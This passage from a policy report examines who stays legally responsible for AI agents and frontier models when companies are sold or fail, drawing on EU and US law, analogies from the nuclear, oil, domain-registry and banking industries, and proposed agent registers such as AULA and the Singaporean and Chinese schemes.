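A sale can also change the regulator. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker belongs to the same group as the maker of the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. If an AI company bought the software firm and the hiring agent already ran on the buyer's model, supervision would move from a national authority to the AI Office. The amended articles have no rule for an investigation already under way.

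The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, and such an order would be worth making before a sale. It can also make a company's promises binding, and reopen the case if the facts change materially. A change of owner might qualify, but a promise binds the company that made it, and the text does not extend it to a buyer of the company's assets.

### Software under the Product Liability Directive

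The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. It covers products placed on the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original wording was "after" that date, so neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered products launched that day. A correction in May fixed this.

Each member state must put the directive into national law by the same date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the directive against a company. They have to rely on the country's existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

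Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of private data. A tenant whose belongings are ruined because an AI agent mismanaged the building's boiler would have a claim, but a customer wrongly refused a refund would not.

A product's manufacturer is whoever makes it or puts their name on it. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they supplied the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software they still control, or from a missing safety update that was still within their control. They have control as long as they can supply updates, directly or through another company.

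An asset sale can leave the manufacturer without control over updates. Suppose the supplier of the boiler agent sells its business in 2027, and the buyer stops updating the copies that landlords run on their own computers. In 2029, one copy overheats a boiler because it lacks a safety update. The seller made the agent but can no longer update it, so it could argue that the defect arose outside its control. The buyer could have updated it, but did not make that copy or put its name on it. The tenant might have no claim against either company under the directive.

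The result changes if the buyer supplies updates on the seller's behalf, because the seller then keeps control. It also changes if the buyer substantially modifies the agent outside the seller's control and supplies the new version, because the buyer then counts as that version's manufacturer. DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. The buyer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not affect. The directive can therefore treat a buyer more favourably if it leaves old copies unchanged than if it tries to improve them. The buyer might still be liable for negligence under national law, because the directive leaves such claims in place.

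### Who pays if the manufacturer has gone

Article 8 sets out whom an injured person can claim from.

1. The manufacturer is liable. So is the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent, if it became part of the product within the manufacturer's control.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. If it has neither, the company that stores and ships the product may be liable.
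3. If the injured person cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces have the same duty.

The distributor's liability depends on whether anyone can identify the manufacturer, not on whether the manufacturer can pay. If a German company made the boiler agent and then went bankrupt, the distributor could avoid liability by naming it. If an American company made the agent and then dissolved, the tenant could still claim from the agent's European importer. A victim may therefore be better off when a defunct manufacturer was based outside the EU, as long as somebody imported the software or represented its maker in the EU.

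Under article 8(5), member states may, but need not, use an existing compensation scheme or create one, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. No contract, including a sale agreement, can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but this does not make the buyer liable.

Two other rules help claimants after a sale. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that transferred its logs in the sale might have nothing to disclose. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect can still ask the court to presume one, after showing that a defect is likely.

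The injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, which company could be liable, so confusion about who owns an agent should not use up that time. But the claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

### US laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that train frontier models, which New York defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

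The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. Under an earlier draft, if a developer transferred full rights in a model and kept none, the recipient became the developer. The amended act does not contain that clause. Lawmakers probably dropped it when they replaced much of the text with California's, a change described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

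California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also defines the developer as whoever trained the model and has no rule for successors. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might notice that nobody was following a safety plan after a sale, but only if the law covers the company that now holds the model.

After a statutory merger, the missing clause should matter little, because the surviving company takes over the developer's duties. A company that buys a finished model in an asset sale has not trained it, and fine-tuning it would probably not make the buyer a frontier developer either, unless the buyer itself used enough computing power to cross the threshold. The seller still counts as the developer, even though it no longer has the model.

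New York does have one rule about ownership. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. But the duty to file falls on a "large frontier developer", and the buyer may not be one. The penalty clause is wider and covers "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a required statement. A regulator could use that clause to argue that the buyer must file, though the buyer could reply that the section never required it to.

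A sale can also change whether the law counts a developer as large. Under New York's RAISE Act, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the same threshold as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer can therefore become large by joining a big corporate group and stop being large by leaving one. Smaller developers must still report serious safety incidents, but the act's main penalties apply only to large ones. A failing developer whose revenue has collapsed could escape those penalties when its safety work is most likely to suffer.

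### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. xAI had trained the Grok models and published a safety framework of the kind California requires from large frontier developers. Which company must now follow that framework depends on how the takeover was legally structured.

| What happened to xAI | Who has the duties for models that xAI trained |
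|---|---|
| It continues as a subsidiary | xAI; SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million |
| It merged into SpaceX | SpaceX, under company law |
| It transferred its models to SpaceX and dissolved | Possibly nobody, as SpaceX did not train them |

The company that trains a new model takes on the duties for it. Even under the last row, then, the gap would cover only older versions of Grok, and it would shrink as SpaceX replaced them. The takeover may not have changed whether xAI counted as large, because companies under common control are affiliates and Musk arguably controlled both xAI and SpaceX.

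Whoever has the duties can also rewrite the framework. Under New York's act, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If SpaceX has the duties, it must have a framework and follow it. But it could replace xAI's commitments with weaker ones, as xAI could have done itself, as long as the new framework still covers the required subjects.

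In New York, the company will also have to name three contacts who can answer the regulator's questions. The act does not require any of them to have the power to stop a model. If the parent company is publicly traded, it only has to list owners of at least 50% and does not have to list former owners.

X, Musk's social network, is a very large online platform, so the EU's AI Office supervises Grok where it forms part of X, regardless of ownership. If Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, used a support agent that the group had built on Grok, the AI Office would generally supervise that too.

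### Agents that fall outside all these laws

Most companies that use agents do not train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's act does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build on other companies' models. The act therefore does not cover the furniture retailer or the buyer of its online shop.

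If the shop served EU customers, the AI Act would require that customers know the refund agent is an AI system and that the company take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments clarify that the company need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Neither duty requires the company to keep logs, name a person who can stop the agent, or tell anyone that the agent has a new owner.

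The table shows what these laws add for four systems after an asset sale. Contract law, data protection law and the ordinary rules on successor liability still apply to all four.

| System | Who has the duty | Who can stop it | Records | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | No specific rule on transfer | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Hiring agent in the EU, from December 2027 | A buyer that rebrands or modifies it, as provider; whoever uses it, as deployer | Trained people with authority | Provider's documents for ten years; deployer's logs for at least six months | Fines, but no compensation scheme |
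| Boiler agent in the EU | The manufacturer, or a buyer that rebrands or substantially modifies it | No rule | Courts can order disclosure | Compensation from liable companies; national schemes are optional |
| Frontier model in New York, from 2027 | Whoever trained it | Contacts for the regulator, with no required power to stop it | Published framework and incident reports | Penalties, but no right for victims to sue under the act |

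An ordinary agent can become high-risk under a new owner. Suppose the buyer of the online shop starts using the refund agent's notes on past customers to decide who may pay for furniture in instalments. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the buyer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer would have to supply documentation and explain the agent's known faults, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses. But the Act did not require the retailer to prepare that documentation while the agent only handled refunds, and the team that built the agent no longer exists.

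Better technical standards alone will not fill the gap for ordinary agents. As Blycha and colleagues observe, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. None of these laws would require either company to record whose agent was using the login at the payment processor after the sale.

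## Industries where duties survive a sale

The AI and product liability laws mostly leave open who takes over a duty when a company sells a business or dissolves. Other industries faced this problem earlier because they run things that need looking after for decades or must keep working when a company fails. Five of their rules concern reactors, oil wells, internet names and banks, so they are evidence about AI agents only by analogy.

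### Consent before transfer: nuclear licences

A company needs a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear reactor. eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, section 50.80 of the federal energy regulations, forbids transferring that licence, "directly or indirectly", unless the NRC first consents in writing. The buyer has to supply as much information about its identity, skills and finances as a first-time applicant would.

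In an ordinary share sale, no regulator has to approve the new shareholders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however, reviews indirect transfers of a licence as well as direct ones, and it counts even placing a new holding company above the existing licence holder as a transfer. Owners therefore can't avoid the review by choosing a different legal form for the deal.

Reactor owners must also set money aside for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site. Most keep it in a trust outside their own control and regularly report the balance to the NRC. When a reactor changes owners, the NRC checks that the buyer will have enough money to decommission it. Buyers of licences for nuclear materials face a similar check, and their application must include proof of decommissioning money, according to FindLaw's *Inalienability of licenses*.

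NRC's *Reactor License Transfers* reports that the agency has reviewed more than 115 transfer applications since 1999, when it approved the sale of a reactor at Three Mile Island. No sale appears to have left a US power reactor without a licensed owner. The rule requiring NRC consent may be only part of the reason, because there are few reactors and their owners are mostly large companies. The count also excludes any unsuitable buyers who never applied.

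The main drawback is delay. The energy company Entergy applied in February 2017 to transfer its closed Vermont Yankee reactor to NorthStar, a demolition firm, and the NRC approved the transfer twenty months later. Applicants also pay for the agency's time. A trust fund can shrink too. After share prices fell in 2008, the NRC had to ask the owners of several plants how they would make up the shortfall.

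### Trailing liability: offshore oil and gas

An offshore platform earns money for years and then costs a great deal to remove. Large oil companies often sell ageing fields to smaller ones, so the last owner may be the least able to pay. Trailing liability keeps a former owner liable if later owners cannot meet the duty to remove the platform.

In the UK, the Petroleum Act 1998 lets a government minister serve a notice on the companies behind an offshore installation. Oil & Gas UK's *Decommissioning* explains that the notice requires them to submit a costed plan for removing the installation. CMS's *Offshore Oil & Gas Decommissioning* notes that they can start the work only once the minister has approved the plan. Every company named in the plan is then responsible for all of it, so if one cannot pay, the others must cover its share.

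Section 34 of the act allows the minister to add former owners to an approved plan. This applies to any company that could have received a notice at any time since the government served the first one, even if that company sold its share years ago. Sellers therefore commonly require the buyer to provide security, such as a bank guarantee or money in a trust. Under a 2008 amendment, the buyer's other creditors cannot take money set aside for this purpose.

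In 2016 Woodside, a large producer, sold the Australian oilfields served by the *Northern Endeavour*, a floating production vessel, to a small company. The buyer went into liquidation in 2020, so the government took over removing the vessel and charged other offshore producers a levy to pay for it. According to the Australian government, Parliament then expanded the rules in August 2021 so that the authorities can call back former owners, and companies related to them, to do such work. The government's guidance describes the provisions as "intentionally broad", because the public should not have to pay.

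Similar US rules impose trailing liability in the Gulf of Mexico. Apache sold its shallow-water fields there to Fieldwood Energy in 2013, and Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2020. The government could still require Apache to decommission the old wells and platforms, and in 2021 Apache recorded a liability of about $1.2 billion for work it might have to do. At the time of the sale, Apache had made Fieldwood provide bonds, bank guarantees and a trust fund, which covered part of the cost. The public was protected, although Apache had failed to pick a buyer that would survive.

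Financial security is expensive for buyers too. A small company that has to set aside money for a platform's removal has less to invest in the field, and some cannot buy at all.

### Clean-up before creditors: the Redwater ruling

Redwater Energy, a small oil company in Alberta, went bankrupt in 2015. It had 127 wells, pipelines and facilities in total (Siskinds, *Supreme Court of Canada Orders Trustee in Bankruptcy to Comply*) and owed its main lender, ATB, about C$5 million. The bankruptcy trustee wanted to sell 17 productive wells and the equipment that served them, and leave the rest to the province. Alberta's regulator ordered the trustee to seal the unwanted wells and clean up the sites.

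In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the regulator by five votes to two. Its plain-language summary, *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), explains that a bankrupt oil company has to fulfil its environmental duties before it pays its creditors. The regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt, so it did not have to make a claim alongside the creditors. Federal law protected the trustee from paying personally, but Blakes' *Supreme Court of Canada Overturns Alberta Court of Appeal in Redwater Decision* (2019) notes that, in the majority's view, it did not let the trustee abandon the bankrupt company's own duties.

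Justice Suzanne Côté dissented. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, she thought that federal law did allow the trustee to walk away and that the provincial orders therefore conflicted with it.

Goodmans' *Redwater Decision* notes that the clean-up comes first even if lenders with security over the company's property recover less. That rule goes well beyond the American *Midlantic* ruling, which only stops a trustee from abandoning property in breach of certain health and safety laws. In 2022 Alberta's appeal court applied *Redwater* to another bankrupt producer, Manitok. The cost of cleaning up its unsold wells had to be covered before contractors could collect on their claims over the wells that had sold.

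The rule can only distribute what the bankrupt company has. It also makes lenders more cautious, because they are now repaid only after a clean-up bill that may exceed everything the company owns. Trident Exploration, a gas producer, shut down three months after the ruling and left behind about 4,700 wells. It blamed low gas prices and local charges, and said the ruling had made its problems worse. Trident had an interest in blaming others, but its lenders did have little reason to pay for an orderly sale if the clean-up would use up the proceeds.

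#### Orphaned wells and bonds that were too small

An orphaned well has no solvent owner to seal it. Governments try to prevent this by requiring companies to provide money or guarantees, called bonds, before they drill, but the bonds have often been far too small.

In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well. It estimated that sealing a well and restoring the site cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end, so the average bond covered roughly a tenth of the lower figure. The minimum bond for a lease, $10,000, had not changed since 1960. By early 2022 states had listed about 130,000 orphaned wells, and Congress had set aside $4.7 billion of public money to deal with them.

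Alberta required a company to pay a deposit only when the regulator's estimate of its assets fell below its estimated clean-up costs, and by then the company might have no cash left. Redwater never had to pay a deposit before it collapsed. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, reported in 2017 that the number of orphaned wells in the province had risen from fewer than 100 to 3,200 in five years.

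Stronger bond requirements can work. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule from the early 2000s that required all producers to post a bond. About 6% left the market immediately, mostly small firms, which were also more likely to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of the remaining firms cut their oil production by about 4%. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply. This study is better evidence than the orphan counts because it compares firms before and after a fixed deadline.

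### Emergency operators: internet registries

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, signs contracts with registry operators, the companies that run domain endings such as .wed. If an operator fails, every website and email address under its ending could stop working.

Registry operators must send an independent company a full copy of their registration data every week and the changes on the other days. ICANN also keeps standby operators under contract. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* names three, including Nominet, which runs the UK's .uk. They have five-year contracts to perform five critical functions, such as directing traffic to the right website and maintaining the record of who registered each name. The emergency service can start when a registry operator exceeds a set amount of downtime in any of these functions. The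 standby operator's contract requires it to hand the registry to a permanent successor if ICANN finds one.

ICANN has used this system for three commercial endings.

| Ending | Taken over | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| .wed | 2017 | The operator's arrangement with its technical supplier ended; about 40 names |
| .desi | 2023 | The operator gave up its contract; about 1,900 names |
| .nowruz | 2024 | The operator's service for looking up registrations was down for too long |

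The last takeover began on July 3, 2024. ICANN (2024) said that the company involved, Asia Green, was also breaking its contracts for four other domain endings. According to Murphy, who covers the domain name industry, the trouble started when Asia Green's technical supplier, CoCCA, ended its contract with the company and began turning services off. CoCCA had also been the supplier for .wed, so in two of the three cases the registry depended on an outside supplier, much as a company with a rented agent does.

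These registries were tiny, so they do not show whether a standby operator could take over one with millions of names. Finding a permanent owner is harder than keeping the service running. ICANN planned to auction .wed in 2021, but by July 2024 nothing had come of the plan.

Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand* explains that the money comes from funds that registry applicants had to set aside. The standard contract required this guarantee for only six years, so a registry that fails in its tenth year may have no fund left. This seems a poor match for a service meant to last indefinitely.

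### Named officers and handovers: British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the current rules to that finding. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce these rules, which began with banks in 2016 and now cover most financial firms.

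Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. A bank must also keep a map of the whole firm that shows who is responsible for what and how the statements fit together. The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* says the map should show that there are "no gaps", and requires the firm to keep it up to date at all times. Old versions stay in the firm's records, and many insurers must keep them for ten years. A similar archive at the furniture retailer would show who was responsible for the refund agent in March, even if the entry has since changed.

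When a senior manager starts a new job, the firm must take all reasonable steps to give them the information they need, including possible rule breaches and regulators' concerns. The FCA wants the handover to include opinions and priorities as well as facts. Because a manager may die or fall ill before writing a handover note, firms commonly ask managers to maintain a "living will", a running note of open problems, according to TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will (December 2019)* (2019).

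These duties help most in a share sale, because the bank continues to exist and has to brief its new managers. In an asset sale, the buyer must brief its own managers, but the handover rule gives it no right to question the seller's managers. Since April 2026, an owner with significant influence over a bank's day-to-day management can also need approval as a senior manager. That makes it harder for a new parent company to run the bank while leaving the blame with local managers.

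#### What the evaluations found

In the PRA's evaluation, 94% of senior managers who responded to a survey said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, as did about 95% of firms. The PRA wrote the rules and supervises the firms that answered. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms concerned. It also measured opinions, not whether banks had fewer failures.

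Penalties take years to impose. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the regulator acknowledged this and saw the regime mainly as a tool for everyday supervision. The PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, for example, five years after the failed migration.

#### Cuts to the regime in 2026

Firms complained about paperwork, and the government and regulators want to halve the burden. In April the PRA gave firms up to six months to send it an updated statement or map, although the firm's own copy must stay current (PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026)). The PRA also relaxed the rule on unexpected vacancies, which had let a stand-in serve for 12 weeks without approval. Now the firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval and the regulator then has up to three months to decide, so an unapproved person could hold the post for almost six months.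 The rules on senior managers' conduct apply to the stand-in from the start.

The government also plans to remove the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the law and let the regulators set their own. Most firms that responded supported this, but the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) records a worry that responsibilities would be diluted without a statutory requirement.

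In October the regulators proposed to go further and stop requiring firms to certify about 139,000 less senior staff each year. They would also let firms simply notify them of some senior appointments. The FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). That implies a current cost of roughly £430 million a year. The FCA concedes that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems, a point that lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* make more bluntly.

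These changes are not final. The consultation closes on January 22, 2027, and the bill needed for the larger ones was still in the House of Commons on November 27. The proposals would still require firms to name senior managers and would keep those managers personally accountable. After ten years of experience, the regulators apparently think naming the top people is worth the cost, but requiring annual certificates for everyone below them is not.

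### What changes when the thing is software

Reactors and wells stay in one place, and nobody can copy them. The rules for them rely on this to different degrees.

| Rule | Depends on a fixed object? | What AI agents would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before transfer | Heavily | An account or login that the agent cannot work without |
| Trailing liability | Partly | A dated record of the owners and versions of each copy |
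| Clean-up before creditors | Partly | A legal duty to shut agents down safely, and a list of copies |
| Emergency operator | No | Standard deposits, and control over the agent's access |
| Named officer with handover | No | A list of agents for each officer |

The NRC can enforce its consent rule because a reactor's owner cannot move it or run a second one in secret. A company could copy an agent to a new owner's servers in minutes, and no regulator could review every agent that changes hands. A consent rule for agents would therefore have to cover access to the systems they use. The refund agent cannot issue refunds without the payment processor, so the processor could refuse to let a new owner use the login until it knew who that owner was. This check would not apply to a licence-and-hire deal, because the original company keeps the login while its engineers leave.

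The principle in Redwater, that a bankrupt company's cleanup duties come before its creditors, fits AI agents better than the details of the case do. Sealing thousands of wells can bankrupt a company, whereas shutting down the refund agent would mostly mean cancelling its login, saving the logs and telling customers whom to contact. Doing that work before paying creditors would cost them very little. An agent that controls boilers would take more time and money to shut down. But the Canadian court enforced duties that already existed in Alberta's law, and no law gives the owner of an ordinary agent a comparable duty. A court also couldn't shut down copies that customers run themselves unless it knew about them.

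Internet registries are the closest match because they are software businesses, but ICANN has two advantages that an emergency operator for agents would lack. All registries perform the same five functions with data in a standard format, so an experienced outsider can take over. ICANN can also have traffic for a domain ending redirected to the new operator without the failed company's help. Someone who received only the refund agent's instructions and notes would still need a model, a payment login and enough knowledge of the refund policy to notice mistakes. For most agents, a standby operator that could only stop the agent and preserve its records would be cheaper and more realistic than one that kept it running.

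Other industries could copy the British rules unchanged, because the rules attach to people and posts. But the rules need a regulator that knows which firms to supervise, and a furniture retailer has no such regulator.

### Should a seller answer for later owners?

Trailing liability can be criticised for making former owners pay for things they no longer control, and this objection is stronger for agents than for wells. Whoever drills a well creates the need to seal it, and later owners usually change the cost only somewhat. An agent's future mistakes depend on what its new owner does. Within a year the buyer may have replaced the model and rewritten the instructions, leaving almost nothing the seller made in use.

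The reply is that the seller does choose the buyer. Suppose a well-funded company offers the retailer $1.9 million for its online shop, and a new company with no other money offers $2 million. After the sale, the refund agent will wrongly refuse $150,000 in refunds, which the new company would be unable to repay. Under the usual rules, the retailer takes the $2 million and the new company's customers lose $150,000. If the retailer had to cover those refunds, the higher offer would be worth only $1.85 million, so it would do better to sell to the well-funded company or demand security from the new one.

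This argument holds only if the seller can judge the buyer's finances and foresee the claims. Apache was a large company with good lawyers, and its buyer still failed. The buyer may also resell the agent to a company with weaker finances, or take less care because another company is liable if it can't pay. Financial security held in a separate fund reduces both problems, although for a $20,000 agent the paperwork might cost more than the protection is worth.

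A narrower rule would suit agents better. The seller could remain liable for harm from faults already in the agent at the sale, but only if the buyer cannot pay, and only up to the price the seller received. That liability should end once the buyer replaces the faulty part. In the refund example, the retailer's liability would cover harm from the line that counts the 30 days from dispatch, but not from a new model the buyer installed in August.

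## Agent registers and expiring permissions

The payment processor can refuse to serve a new owner only if it can find out who owns the refund agent. Researchers, companies and several governments are working on registers that would let it look this up. Most are designs or early trials, and nobody has yet shown that a register can keep track of an agent through a sale.

### How a register check works

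For the refund agent, the check would have four parts.

1. The agent has an identifier, a unique code that stays the same when its model or instructions change.
2. The retailer holds a credential for the agent, a small digital file containing the identifier, the company's name, the actions it allows and an expiry date. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, so that anyone can detect a forgery.
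3. A register lists the agent's current accountable entity and shows whether anyone has cancelled the credential.
4. When the agent asks for a refund, the payment processor checks the signature, the date and the register. If any check fails, it refuses.

Without the refusal, the retailer would lose nothing by letting its entry go out of date.

Alan Chan and colleagues set out an early version of this idea in "IDs for AI Systems" (2024). They noted that after an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and people may not know whom to contact to shut down a faulty system. They proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration. They thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people.

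A session ID helps investigators examine a single act. When a business is sold, each configured agent also needs its own ID, because a session may last only minutes and the buyer will start thousands of new ones.

The technical standards are incomplete. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only one as ready for use, and that one identifies running programs but does not cover what they are allowed to do. None of the ten covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement, and the gaps are widest where one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. A valid credential also cannot guarantee good behaviour, since a model's answers can vary.

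Someone who copies an agent may also be able to copy its secret key, unless special hardware protects the key. If the retailer kept a copy of the refund agent for its showrooms, both copies could pass the processor's check until the issuer cancelled the old credential.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, covers changes of owner. A company registers each agent before it starts work. The first document, which they compare to a birth certificate, records who owns the agent and how it was created. A second sets out what the agent may do, who decides cases the agent cannot decide, and how to shut it down.

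When the agent gets a new owner, the register gains a new entry, and nobody can alter or delete earlier entries without detection. In October, the register would still show that the retailer owned the refund agent in March and that the buyer owned it in September.

AULA does not allow an entry with ambiguous ownership, so the retailer and the buyer would have to agree who owned the agent before anyone could register the transfer. The retailer may still run the agent for the buyer for six months after the sale, so the entry would need to show both the owner and the operator, with dates for each.

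Anyone can look up an agent in the public part of the register and see that it has an identified owner and whether somebody has revoked its authority. The public part contains no names. The registrar keeps the owner's identity and discloses it when the law provides for this. A business that deals with the agent gets the owner's name from the agent's credential.

#### Losing authority by default

An owner can revoke an agent's authority at any time. The system then notifies the other businesses that deal with the agent and cancels the credentials of any agents that agent has created. A business that misses the message will still stop accepting the agent's credential when it expires, so the expiry date limits how long a revoked agent can go on acting.

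The owner can also require the agent to "call home", or contact the owner regularly to keep its authority. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys cinema tickets. It must call five times every 24 hours to ask how many to buy, and if nobody answers, it buys none.

An agent that has lost its owner therefore loses its authority when its credential expires or it misses too many calls. Registered businesses then refuse to deal with it. The refund agent kept working after the team leader left because nobody did anything, but under AULA that inaction would cause it to stop.

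This depends on who answers the calls. If the retailer sets up a server to answer them automatically, the server could keep approving the agent for years after the last person who understood it has left. At least some of the calls need to reach the responsible officer.

After revoking an agent's authority, the owner can still be bound to people who deal with the agent in good faith and have not heard of the change. AULA reduces this risk because those people's software would reject the agent's orders. Businesses can also agree by contract that a revocation counts as notice. Blycha and colleagues think legislation would be needed to make it count as notice to anyone outside such a contract.

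#### How far to trust the design

No company has published a field test of AULA. Blycha and colleagues describe its ability to prevent certain failures as a design claim that still needs a formal specification. They are running simulations at a supercomputing centre to compare the harm that agents cause with and without AULA, but have not reported results. The company Nooriam developed and maintains AULA's two open protocols, and Blycha and colleagues invite governments and companies to discuss building the system. Their paper therefore has a commercial purpose as well as a scholarly one.

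AULA also does little to ensure that the registered owner can pay. Businesses can require insurance or a guarantee in their contracts with each other, but a customer who is owed a refund is not a party to those contracts. Blycha and colleagues describe a rival proposal by the law professor Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration, the highest of which requires the agent's deployer to post a bond. A bond could make sense for an agent that handles large payments.

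### Singapore's registers

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is building a register of the AI agents that the country's 150,000 public officers use. The register will track each agent's owner and activities, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). It is part of a set of tools that some officers were testing in June, with a wider launch planned for later in the year. Other tools in the set could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. These controls stay the same when GovTech replaces an outside supplier's AI tool, which addresses one risk of changing supplier.

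On November 4, 2026, member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national register that different organisations could use to verify an agent's identity and mandate. She argued that people can no longer treat agents as machines that humans operate (CNA, *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents*, 2026).

Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but did not promise a register. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government will work with industry first and then assess whether a register is needed. Lau wants any system to establish who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she told Parliament. GovTech was still developing its internal register then.

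An internal government register is much easier to run than a national one because the government employs the officers, controls their accounts and knows when they change jobs. In this respect it resembles the sponsor fields in company software. A national register would have to track agents as they move between companies that the government does not manage, and those companies would have to report their own sales and reorganisations.

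Singapore is also trying two narrower approaches. Its central bank is working with financial firms on a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and keeps a record for auditors. Another agency is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the internet's domain name system (DNS) could identify agents. DNS already lets any computer look up a name, so this would not require a new network.

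Other groups have proposed using the domain name system to register AI agents. Domain Brief, a German trade newsletter, describes about half a dozen competing proposals in *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on them in July but had not formed a working group. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* covers another such plan.

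The proposal most relevant to company sales is DNSid, from Identity Digital, a large operator of domain endings. It aims to keep a responsible party traceable even after a domain changes owner. The buyer of the online shop would probably also buy its web address. Without a history of who was responsible for the address, the March customer might look it up in October and conclude that the buyer had refused the refund.

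### China's split-knowledge scheme

China has built a national system that links an agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing their name to the businesses the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who come from organisations involved in building the system, describe how it works in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They wrote before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they report no measurements.

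The Ministry of Public Security knows the owner's identity but not which agents the owner has. The State Information Center, a separate government body, can link an agent to a coded reference but does not know whose it is. An authority therefore needs both records to trace an agent to its owner. He et al. call this split-knowledge binding.

An owner proves their identity once, then completes a short registration step for each agent. The agent signs its requests with its own key. A business that requires accountability checks a signed proof each time the agent calls its service, so a cancelled credential stops working at the next call. Businesses can also choose not to ask for proof, but then the agent's actions may be untraceable.

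The argument for such a system resembles the case for thin identity. He and colleagues think monitoring, published reputations and limits on what an agent can do are useful additions, but that only a reliable way to trace an act to a legal person can support a claim in court.

They acknowledge that the privacy protection is limited, because the mathematics does not prevent the state from identifying an owner if it can compel both bodies to cooperate. They argue that the split at least leaves a record of the request in two organisations. Those records give some protection if an independent court can examine them, but very little if no one can.

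The scheme also suits individuals better than shops. A person whose agent books medical appointments has good reason not to reveal their name to every website. A customer with a $400 refund claim needs to know which company to complain to, and shouldn't have to persuade two government bodies to release the name. Agents that serve the public could show the company's name while the responsible officer's name stays in a private record.

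A verified name can also belong to the wrong party. He and colleagues note that someone can register an agent as a front for whoever is really responsible. A careless sale could have a similar effect. If the retailer just handed over the refund agent's secret key, the two records would still lead to the retailer. The buyer would need to register the agent again under its own identity, and somebody would have to cancel the old link.

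### The Legal Entity Identifier

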